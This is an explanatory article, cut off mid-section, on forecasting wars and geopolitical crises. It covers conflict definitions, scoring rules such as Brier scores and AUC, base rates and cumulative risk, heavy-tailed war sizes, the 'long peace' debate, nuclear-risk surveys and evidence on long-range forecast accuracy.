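# Forecasting Geopolitical Conflict: Foreseeable Flashpoints, Sudden Crises and the Limits of Long Horizons

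## What it means to forecast a conflict

Conflict forecasting means estimating whether, where and when wars and other violent political crises will happen, and how deadly they will be. Governments, armies and aid agencies use these estimates to decide where to send diplomats, troops and food. Forecasting whether two neighbours with an old border quarrel will be at war next month is a very different problem from forecasting whether they will have fought by 2050.

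A forecast for next month depends mostly on what is happening now. If two armies are already shelling each other, they will probably still be doing so in four weeks, and if the border is quiet, it will probably stay quiet. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, report that a decade of research has made models much better at predicting that a war or a peace will continue. Even sophisticated models still miss changes, such as a sudden escalation or a spread to a new region. Short-range forecasters therefore watch for signs of change, and get little help from facts such as national income or regime type, which barely shift from month to month. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, argues that such data cannot predict short-term swings in violence. The strongest predictors in current models are records of recent deaths.

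A forecast for 2050 relies mostly on different evidence: how often similar rivals have fought, whether the quarrel is likely to outlast the present governments, and how the balance of power between the two sides will shift. Nobody can know where the two armies will stand in 2041, and the forecaster doesn't need to, because fighting in any year before the deadline makes the answer yes, and the risk adds up over the years.

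A *flashpoint* is a place or pair of parties, such as India and Pakistan, with a known dispute that people can identify years ahead as a possible source of fighting. A *structural factor* is a slowly changing condition, such as income, population, past conflict or the balance of power, that raises or lowers the risk of conflict. A *trigger* is the event or decision that starts a conflict at a particular moment, such as the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. A *sudden crisis* is an outbreak that most forecasters thought unlikely shortly before it happened, whether or not it happened at a known flashpoint.

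### What counts as a conflict

Forecasters need to define "have fought" before they can put a number on it. Most researchers use the definition from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project whose records start in 1946. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict that causes at least 1,000 such deaths in a year is a war.

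Battle-related deaths include civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment. They exclude killings that deliberately target civilians and, as UCDP notes in its guide to the death counts, deaths from hunger and disease.

The details of how a conflict is defined can determine whether a forecast is correct. Thirty battle deaths between June and September count as an armed conflict, but thirty between November and February may not, because neither calendar year need reach 25. The threshold also applies to each pair of opponents separately, so a government that fights two rebel groups, with 20 deaths in each fight, is not recorded as being in an armed conflict. In Eritrea, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the first year with 25 of them came three years later. A forecast made in 1960 that no armed conflict would start there before 1963 would have been correct according to the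 data, even though people had been killed in the fighting by then. The older Correlates of War project, an American collection of war data, sets its threshold for war at 1,000 battle deaths within any twelve months, which removes the calendar problem but leaves out small conflicts.

The two questions about the neighbours therefore differ in threshold as well as date. "At war" means 1,000 deaths, while "have fought" might mean only 25. In that case, a border clash that killed 30 soldiers in 2038 would settle the 2050 question, though few people would call it a war.

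Researchers also sort conflicts by who is fighting. An interstate conflict has governments on both sides. In an intrastate conflict, a government fights one or more rebel groups; most people would call a large one a civil war. If foreign troops join in, UCDP calls it an internationalised intrastate conflict rather than an interstate one, because the original dispute is still between a government and its rebels.

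Many confrontations never reach 25 deaths. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers these by listing every case from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another short of war. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) starts instead from what leaders perceive. It defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's top decision-makers see a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. By that definition a crisis can end without a shot being fired, so a forecaster who predicts "a crisis" has to say which list will determine whether one occurred.

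### How much conflict there is

In the Peace Research Institute Oslo's (PRIO) yearly overview of UCDP's figures, published in *Conflict Trends* in June, Rustad (2026) counts 65 state-based conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, six more than in any earlier year since 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from four in 2024 and, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), two in 2023. They include the conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia. Thirteen of the 65 were wars. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of battle deaths worldwide, so a forecast of next year's global total depends largely on that war.

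The death toll needs more care. Rustad's summary gives about 245,000 "battle-related deaths" for 2025, but by UCDP's definitions that figure covers organised violence of every kind. About 153,000 people died in battles that involved a state. Another 14,500 died in fights between armed groups with no government on either side, such as Mexican drug cartels, and governments and armed groups deliberately killed some 76,500 civilians. (PRIO's web page for the report has "more than 255,000", which does not fit these parts.)

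The score of a forecast about 2025 depends on which deaths are counted. Conflict deaths rose from 188,000 in 2024 to 245,000 in 2025. PRIO's press release describes this as a rise in battle deaths, but deliberate killings of civilians rose by about 62,000, more than the whole increase, and Rustad ranks 2025 below 2024 for deaths in state-based conflict. A forecaster who predicted a fall in state-based battle deaths would have been correct, even though far more people died overall, tens of thousands of them in the massacre at El Fasher in Sudan.

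### Four kinds of statement about the future

People make several kinds of statement about coming wars and often judge one kind by the standards of another.

A **dated prediction** is a claim that something will happen by a certain time. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Collin Meisel and Caleb Petry, who build long-range models at the University of Denver, give the example of predicting that the United States will fight a war with China in 2025. Such a prediction turns out right or wrong, and this one would have been wrong. One correct prediction proves little, since the predictor may have been lucky.

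A **probability forecast** gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 3% chance that two rivals fight before the end of 2027. If they do fight, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 3% chance do happen. It takes many forecasts to judge whether the probabilities were accurate. Probabilities suit war because, according to Meisel and Petry, the best statistical studies have found that its outbreak is partly a matter of chance. They compare such events to divorce, where one may know that about half of this year's marriages will end but not which ones.

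A **conditional projection** traces what follows from stated assumptions. For example, if one country's economy keeps growing faster than its rival's, it will be able to outspend the rival on arms by a certain year. Meisel and Petry reserve the word "forecast" for this kind of statement, which can confuse a reader who expects a probability. They argue that war itself is unusually hard to foresee, but that many of the pressures behind it can be studied, such as shifts in power, economic growth and population growth where resources are scarce. They add that a projection may help prevent the war it points to, by prompting leaders to ease the tension. But anyone whose warning of war was wrong can claim that this happened, so a projection is easier to trust when its makers have said beforehand which assumptions would have to change for the danger to pass.

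A **scenario** is a detailed account of one possible future that planners use to test their plans, without claiming it is the most likely outcome. A navy might imagine a three-month blockade of a strait and ask whether its fuel would last. The exercise is useful whether the chance of a blockade is 2% or 20%, and the scenario is not inaccurate if no blockade happens.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

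A forecast can be properly scored only if it gives a probability and a date. Suppose that on 1 January a forecaster estimates, for each of five pairs of rivals, the probability of an armed conflict between them before the year ends. The *horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date by which its outcome is known, is one year. By 31 December, two of the five pairs have fought.

| Pair | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Gap squared |
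|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | fought (1) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | did not fight (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.4 | fought (1) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | did not fight (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.1 | did not fight (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, 0.81 divided by 5, or 0.162. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses this 0-to-2 scale, on which the 50% forecaster scores 0.5. Readers comparing scores from two studies need to check which scale each one used.

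Forecasters get the best (lowest) Brier score, on average, by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance is 40% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 40%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.40 by saying 0%.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Five forecasts at five different levels are far too few to test it. We can conclude only that the probabilities were about right on average, since they add up to 2.1 and two conflicts happened.

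*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve). Here, comparing each pair that fought with each pair that did not gives six comparisons, and the AUC is the share in which the pair that fought had the higher forecast. A's 0.8 is higher than the forecasts for B, D and E. C's 0.4 is higher than those for D and E but lower than B's 0.6. The AUC is therefore five out of six, or 0.83. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting.

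A forecaster can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the other way round. If the forecaster had halved all five numbers, the order would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.83, but the forecasts would add up to about one conflict when two happened, and the Brier score would worsen to 0.22. A forecaster who gave all five pairs 40% would be perfectly calibrated, since two in five did fight, but would have an AUC of 0.5 because the forecasts don't separate the pairs that fought from those that didn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Giving five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% is worse calibrated if one of the five wins, but clearly more useful. Its Brier score in that case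 is also better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

### Why "no war" scores so well

A forecaster who gave all five pairs a 0% chance would have scored 0.40, the worst result so far. But conflict was common in that artificial set, and it is very rare among real countries. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. In 2025, the worst year for interstate conflict since records began, perhaps ten of those pairs fought, in eight conflicts, one of which (in the Red Sea) had more than two main parties. A forecaster who said "no war" for every pair would have been right more than 99.9% of the time, with a Brier score of about 0.0005, but would have given no warning of any conflict, including those between Russia and Ukraine and between India and Pakistan.

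The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ignoring rare events. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster who always states the true base rate *b* (how often an event of that kind has happened in comparable cases) can expect a score of *b*(1−*b*). For an event with a 5% chance, that is 0.0475, while a forecaster who says "never" can expect 0.05, which is only 0.0025 worse. The same formula means that an average over mixed questions depends mostly on those with base rates near 50%. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have 5%. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but is only average on the 50% questions scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than average on the 50% questions scores about 0.10, and looks like the better forecaster. A Brier score therefore means little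 without the score that quoting the base rate would earn on the same questions.

A forecaster who always says "no war" gives every pair the same number and so gets an AUC of only 0.5. But a model can have a high AUC even when most of its warnings are false. Suppose a model flags 100 of the 18,528 pairs as dangerous, including all ten that fight. Its AUC is 0.998, though 90 of its 100 warnings are false. Peaceful pairs are so numerous, and mostly so easy to recognise, that sorting them correctly pushes the figure up. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) makes this case and recommends looking at *precision*, the share of warnings that come true, together with *recall*, the share of actual conflicts that the warnings caught. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In *Triangulating War* (2018), a study of wars between states, a model that took account of the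 network of relations among countries beat a simpler one in all eleven test sets by AUC, but in only six by precision and recall.

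## Framing the question and setting a base rate

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border, mostly with clubs and stones. The two governments reported 24 deaths in total, one short of the 25 needed to count as an armed conflict in the Uppsala data. Outside estimates of the Chinese losses are higher. Whether a forecast of "no conflict between India and China in 2020" was right therefore depends on which death count is used, and the question "Will there be a war over the border?" has the same flaw.

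### Writing a question that can be settled

Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is ready. It passes if someone who could see the whole future could answer yes or no without asking for clarification. "Will there be a war over the border?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how many deaths make a war, whose soldiers have to be fighting, by what date, and whose count to use.

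A well-specified question would be "Will the Uppsala Conflict Data Program record at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in fighting between the governments of India and China in any one calendar year from 2027 to 2051?" It fixes the parties, the threshold, the deadline and the source. Because the deadline is 25 years away, a careful writer would also specify which source to use if the programme closes. The Uppsala researchers revise old counts, so the writer would also specify which edition of the data decides the answer.

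*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey on nuclear risk whose questions come close to this standard. They ask for the probability that militarised conflict between two named rivals will cause more than 500 deaths in one calendar year, by 1 January 2030. The wording specifies nearly everything except which death count will be used to determine the answer.

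A precisely worded question may leave out what the asker cares about. A blockade or the seizure of a valley could change the balance of power in the Himalayas with fewer than 100 deaths. Forecasters usually address this by asking several questions, for example at thresholds of 25 and 1,000 deaths, and giving a probability for each.

The answer needs to be worded as carefully as the question. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance". Williams and colleagues recount that Kennedy reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. They also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

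### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts as comparable. India and China have shared a long frontier since Chinese troops entered Tibet in 1950, and they have fought one war, in 1962. That is a rate of 1.3% a year over the 76 years from 1950 through 2025.

A forecaster could instead count wars among all countries. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which a new war began every 1.91 years on average. Spread over today's 18,528 pairs of countries, that rate gives each pair a tiny risk. Or, since India and China both have nuclear weapons, the forecaster could count only pairs in which both sides had them. In the table, a pair-year is one pair of states over one year, and India's nuclear status dates from its 1974 test.

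| Comparison class | Wars | Annual risk for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| India and China since 1950 | 1 in 76 years | 1.3% |
| Pairs of nuclear-armed states since 1949 | 1 (India and Pakistan, 1999) in about 1,600 pair-years | 0.06% |
| All pairs of states | 1 every 1.91 years among 18,528 pairs | 0.003% |

The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest, and each is flawed. The pair's own history contains only one war in 76 years, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.03% to 7%. The nuclear class consists mostly of pairs with nothing to fight about, such as Britain and France. The class of all pairs includes pairs as unlikely to fight as Bolivia and Nepal. Clauset also objects to this class because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of countries, so dividing by the number of pairs makes war look rarer over time even if wars start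 as often as ever.

The pair's own record deserves the most weight here, because the quarrel that caused the 1962 war is still unresolved. Nuclear weapons, which neither side had in 1962, are a reason to go somewhat lower. A range of 0.5% to 2% a year seems defensible. (Statistical models can make such adjustments for each country more systematically.)

The base rate also depends on which years the forecaster counts. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) gives Clauset's count of large interstate wars as one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, one every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939, and one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. A forecaster who uses the 1914 to 1939 rate will expect large wars almost five times as often as one who uses the 1940 to 2003 rate.

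### From a yearly risk to a 25-year risk

The *annual risk* is the chance that an event happens in a particular year, given that it has not happened before. The *cumulative risk* is the chance that it happens at least once before a stated date. If the annual risk is *p* every year, the chance of no event in one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no event in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The cumulative risk over *T* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

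For India and China over 25 years:

| Annual risk | Cumulative risk over 25 years | Yearly risks added up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 25% |
| 2% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 72% | 125% |

The last column shows the common error of adding the yearly risks. This works well enough when they are tiny, but it counts futures with two wars twice, and at 5% a year it gives a probability above 100%. The opposite error is to average them. Someone who treats a risk of about 2% in every year as a risk of about 2% for the whole period is too low by a factor of 20. People make this mistake easily when they judge a distant deadline by how likely war feels now.

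The yearly risks needn't be equal. If a crisis puts the risk at 10% in each of the next two years, and it then drops to 0.5% for the other 23, the forecaster multiplies the chances of avoiding conflict in each year and subtracts the result from 1 to get a cumulative risk of 28%.

A long quiet spell is weak evidence about the annual risk of war. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, and 25 years pass without a war. The chance of that is 88% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one, so the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to 88/(88 + 60), or about 59%. The forecast chance of a war over the next 25 years falls only from 26% to 23%. The forecaster would need about 194 years without a war to become 95% sure of the lower rate.

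A constant yearly risk is an approximation. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between successive military disputes involving the same two states, from 1816 to 2014. If each pair had the same fixed risk, the gaps would follow an exponential curve, in which very long gaps are rare. Instead, they found many short gaps and a long tail of gaps lasting decades. This suggests that the risk is highest soon after a clash and declines as peace lasts. But some of the pattern may come from pooling the pairs, because a mixture of quarrelsome and friendly pairs, each with its own fixed risk, would produce a similar curve. Most of these disputes also fell far short of war. For a pair that has just fought, a constant-risk formula probably puts too little of the risk in the first few years.

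### "Somewhere" and "here"

If a new war between states starts every 1.91 years on average, the chance of one starting in any given year is about 52%. Clauset simulates the future by giving every year that same chance, which makes the probability of a war starting somewhere within five years about 97%. Allowing several wars to begin in the same year, while keeping the average the same, lowers this to 93%. Real wars are a little more bunched than either version implies. The longest gap in the record is 18 years, and a steady random process at this rate would produce a gap that long in fewer than 1% of records of the same length.

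At 1% a year, the chance of war between India and China over the same five years is only about 5%, even though a new war between states somewhere in the world can be very likely. The cumulative-risk formula applies across places as well as years. If there are 100 quarrels around the world, each with an independent 0.5% annual risk of war, the chance that at least one becomes a war in a given year is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Over five years it is 92%, although the chance for each quarrel is only 2.5%. A forecast of "a new war between states by 2031" will therefore very probably be right, but it gives a foreign ministry almost no help in deciding where to send its diplomats.

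### How large a war will be

Lewis Fry Richardson, the English scientist who pioneered numerical weather forecasting, noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a *power law*. The probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a constant that sets how quickly large wars become rare. Clauset tested this on the 95 wars with modern methods and found that it fits those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α about 1.53. About 30% of the wars above that threshold should therefore reach ten times its size, 9% a hundred times and nearly 3% a thousand times. Nobody is even twice as tall as the average adult, but the Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers, while the median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900.

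Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A single enormous war can greatly change its average, so the average size of past wars is a poor guide to future ones. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts of the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. With no upper limit on deaths, the tail was so heavy that the average size would be infinite. No war can kill more people than are alive, so they fitted the tail with that limit and estimated that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average in the record. Their data are rough. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, may have killed 13 million people or a tenth of that. But the tail remained heavy when they removed up to a tenth of the largest conflicts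 at random.

The size of a war is also hard to forecast once it has begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared each year's battle deaths with the next year's in wars from 1946 to 2008. Deaths often held steady, but each year of war brought about a 10% chance that they would double and a 1% chance that they would rise tenfold or more. Falls of the same size were about as likely. At those rates, a war that lasts another ten years has a 65% chance of at least one doubling and nearly a 10% chance of a tenfold rise.

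The researchers then simulated civil wars, drawing the length, first-year deaths and yearly changes from the historical record. The distribution of simulated death tolls closely matched the real one. Without the yearly changes, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. The researchers also forecast death tolls for hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. Most of the simulated tolls for each country lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000, a range too wide for planning hospitals or refugee camps.

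Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. The evidence on these is thinner, because only 18 lasted long enough to compare one year with another. To reproduce the sizes of wars between states, the researchers had to use the pattern of civil wars, multiply the starting deaths by 20 and let the fighting change twice a year. This shows that escalation could explain the largest wars, but other mechanisms might fit as well.

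### Did war change after 1945?

Great powers have rarely fought each other directly since 1945, a period that the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "long peace". A forecaster has to decide whether to take the base rate from the whole historical record or only from the years since 1945.

Clauset tested whether the recent calm could be luck. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated history thousands of times, keeping the dates on which wars began but drawing each war's size at random from the 95 real ones. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. A peace like the recent one would therefore be ordinary even if nothing had changed. Periods as violent as 1914 to 1939 were less common, appearing in 11%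 of the histories.

He also asked how long the calm would have to last to be convincing. If large wars continued at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before 95% of the simulated histories were more violent than the real one. The earlier paper that this work builds on gave 100 to 140 years. Without any large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's war in Ukraine has already ruled out that scenario. One large war since 2003 is still within the postwar pace, so the war in Ukraine doesn't settle whether the calm is convincing.

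Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion with their longer record. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so if they arrive at random, 60 years would pass without one about half the time. Scaling old death tolls up to today's world population shortens the average wait to 35 years and lowers the chance of 60 years without one to about 18%, which is still too high to prove that the rate has changed.

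But large wars are so rare that failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Clauset concedes that his method can rule out only a dramatic shift. He told Nautilus in 2018 that a model that included where wars were fought, by whom and why might detect a change after fewer years of peace.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* made the best-known case that violence has declined. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, he wrote that the long peace is a fact about great powers and rich countries, and doesn't show whether a catastrophic war is possible. He also pointed to evidence that a count of wars leaves out. Conscription and military spending as a share of the economy have fallen, and France and Germany no longer plan to fight each other. This is an argument about comparison classes, and it is strong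 for France and Germany, since it would be strange to forecast a war between them from their record since 1823. Pinker's claim that wars of conquest had all but vanished looks much weaker since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Other statisticians have found a change in the same data. Nils Lid Hjort, writing for the University of Oslo in 2018, searched the 51 largest wars for the date that best divided them into two groups, and found February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The constant α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it, so very large wars had become much rarer. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But that figure overstates the evidence, because Hjort chose the date that made the two groups differ most. Tests that did not fix the date in advance gave weaker results, and their lowest *p*-value was 0.06.

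*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020), a fuller analysis of all 95 wars, puts the most likely break at 1950. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. Mathematicians at the University of York found improvements in the 1830s and over roughly the past 30 years. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds some evidence that the risk of dying in battle, measured against population, has fallen since 1947. Clauset distrusts such measures because the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Most of these teams find improvement, but the dates they give span more than a century, so it is hard to say what caused it or whether it will last.

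The dispute hardly matters for some forecasts. The chance of at least one large war somewhere in the next 25 years is about 97% at the average rate since 1823 and 87% at the postwar rate. The dispute matters much more for the worst wars. If the risk of war doesn't change over time, as Clauset's model assumes, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century, or about 13% over 25 years. If wars above 7,061 deaths start as often as before but their sizes follow Hjort's post-1965 pattern, the 25-year figure is about half a percent. I wouldn't call either figure a measurement, because Hjort's pattern is based on only 14 wars, none of them nearly as deadly as the Second World War.

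### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

No nuclear war has killed millions of people, so forecasters have no useful base rate and have to rely on judgement. Between March and May 2024, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will cause the deaths of more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The respondents were 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public.

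Solving the cumulative-risk formula for *p* converts each answer into an annual risk, *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*), where *P* is the cumulative risk and *T* is about 21 years.

| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

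The median expert's forecast amounts to one catastrophe in about 400 years, and the median superforecaster's to one in about 2,100. Under both forecasts, the most likely outcome is no catastrophe by 2045, so that outcome would barely help to show which is right. Someone who starts out thinking the two medians equally likely to be right, and then sees 21 years without a catastrophe, should think the superforecasters' median only 51% likely to be right.

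The superforecasters' record gives only limited support for siding with them. Most of the evidence for that kind of skill comes from questions with horizons of one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and no one has shown that it carries over to rare events decades away. The experts' forecasts differ from one another more than the two groups' medians do. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Some of that spread may be due to the question's wording, which doesn't say whether deaths in a famine after a nuclear war would count.

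Annual risks also make it easier to compare surveys with different deadlines, provided they cover similar events. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. In a 1997 survey, specialists put the chance of any use of nuclear weapons in combat at the equivalent of 0.68% a year. Both figures are far above the 2024 ones, but a single bomb would have counted in the 1997 and 2005 surveys. Experts in a 2022 tournament put the risk of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year.

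Either estimate would justify a serious effort to reduce the risk, so the fivefold gap between them matters less than it seems for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. A 0.05% annual chance of at least 10 million deaths averages out to about 4,800 deaths a year, and the experts' figure to about 24,000.

The survey's shorter-term forecasts can be tested sooner. The median expert gave a 20% chance that fighting between India and Pakistan would kill more than 500 people in a single year before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 6.5%. The Uppsala researchers recorded an armed conflict between the two countries in 2025, but their definition requires only 25 deaths.

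## What the record shows about accuracy at 5, 10 and 25 years

To measure the accuracy of long-range forecasts, researchers have to use ones whose deadlines have passed, and most of those weren't written in a form that anyone can check.

### Why there is so little evidence

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for a reliable record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He was working for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that has to estimate the distant effects of its grants. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal, with optimists citing old forecasts that looked prescient and sceptics citing ones that had failed. He wanted large collections of scored forecasts, but found it hard to learn much from the few that existed.

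One reason was vague wording. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is much easier to judge. It was wrong, as the figure was about 370. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at 232 million, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted people only from the age of 15.

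Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they said 50% but badly overconfident if they said 90%. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy, since anyone can be right by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

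Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but the assessors treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The assessors marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

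Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer warned that Europe would return to instability and war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that the forecast was therefore quite accurate, but it seems fairer to call it untested.

Muehlhauser thought that two projects led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. The Good Judgment Project asked mostly about the next one to six months, so its results are little help in judging the accuracy of forecasts made decades ahead. The older project, Expert Political Judgment, included some questions with deadlines 25 years away, but by 2019 nobody had published their scores.

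### One to five years: *Expert Political Judgment*

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock asked 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, for about 28,000 predictions. The questions covered elections, economies, defence spending, borders and the risk of conflict between states. Most had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Random guessing on these questions would be right a third of the time.

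Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he writes that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Many people retold this as "experts are no better than chance". Tetlock has since complained that commentators exaggerated how badly the experts did, citing a 2012 *New York Times* article called "Political Scientists Are Lousy Forecasters".

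The table below gives the experts' scores from the book as percentages, converted from the figures Muehlhauser reproduces in his notes for Open Philanthropy. The second column gives the typical calibration error, and the third gives discrimination, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted.

| Forecasts | Calibration gap | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
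| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The experts clearly knew something, because they predicted some of the variation in outcomes, and a forecaster who gave the same probabilities to every question would predict none. But they knew barely more than well-informed people from other fields, and they were overconfident. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. That much overconfidence is enough to cancel out real knowledge. Someone who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. Saying 70% would have earned a better score of 0.21.

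Experts' accuracy also varied widely around the average. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces an online debate about the book, one group would have lost soundly to the chimpanzee, while another beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules too. Tetlock called the weaker group "hedgehogs", people who explain most things with one big idea, and the stronger group "foxes", who draw on many ideas.

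The experts may also have had little reason to do their best. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that the study had no public winners or losers and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get professionals to take part.

The table shows a gentle decline in accuracy, from 16% of the variation explained to 13%, and Muehlhauser was surprised at how small it was. Yet Tetlock's book is often cited as evidence that accuracy falls to chance after five years, and Tetlock himself wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts had "declined toward chance five years out". The book contained almost no data on longer horizons, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

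### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, online 2023, print 2024) scores the 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. The forecasts are about nuclear proliferation and border changes, which are closely tied to war, rather than war itself.

Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 were specialists in proliferation and 9 in secession, civil war and border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists.

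In each year, the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three did: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. India was on the list only in 1988, and the other two were on it in both years, so 5 of the 42 questions ended in proliferation, a base rate of 12% over 25 years.

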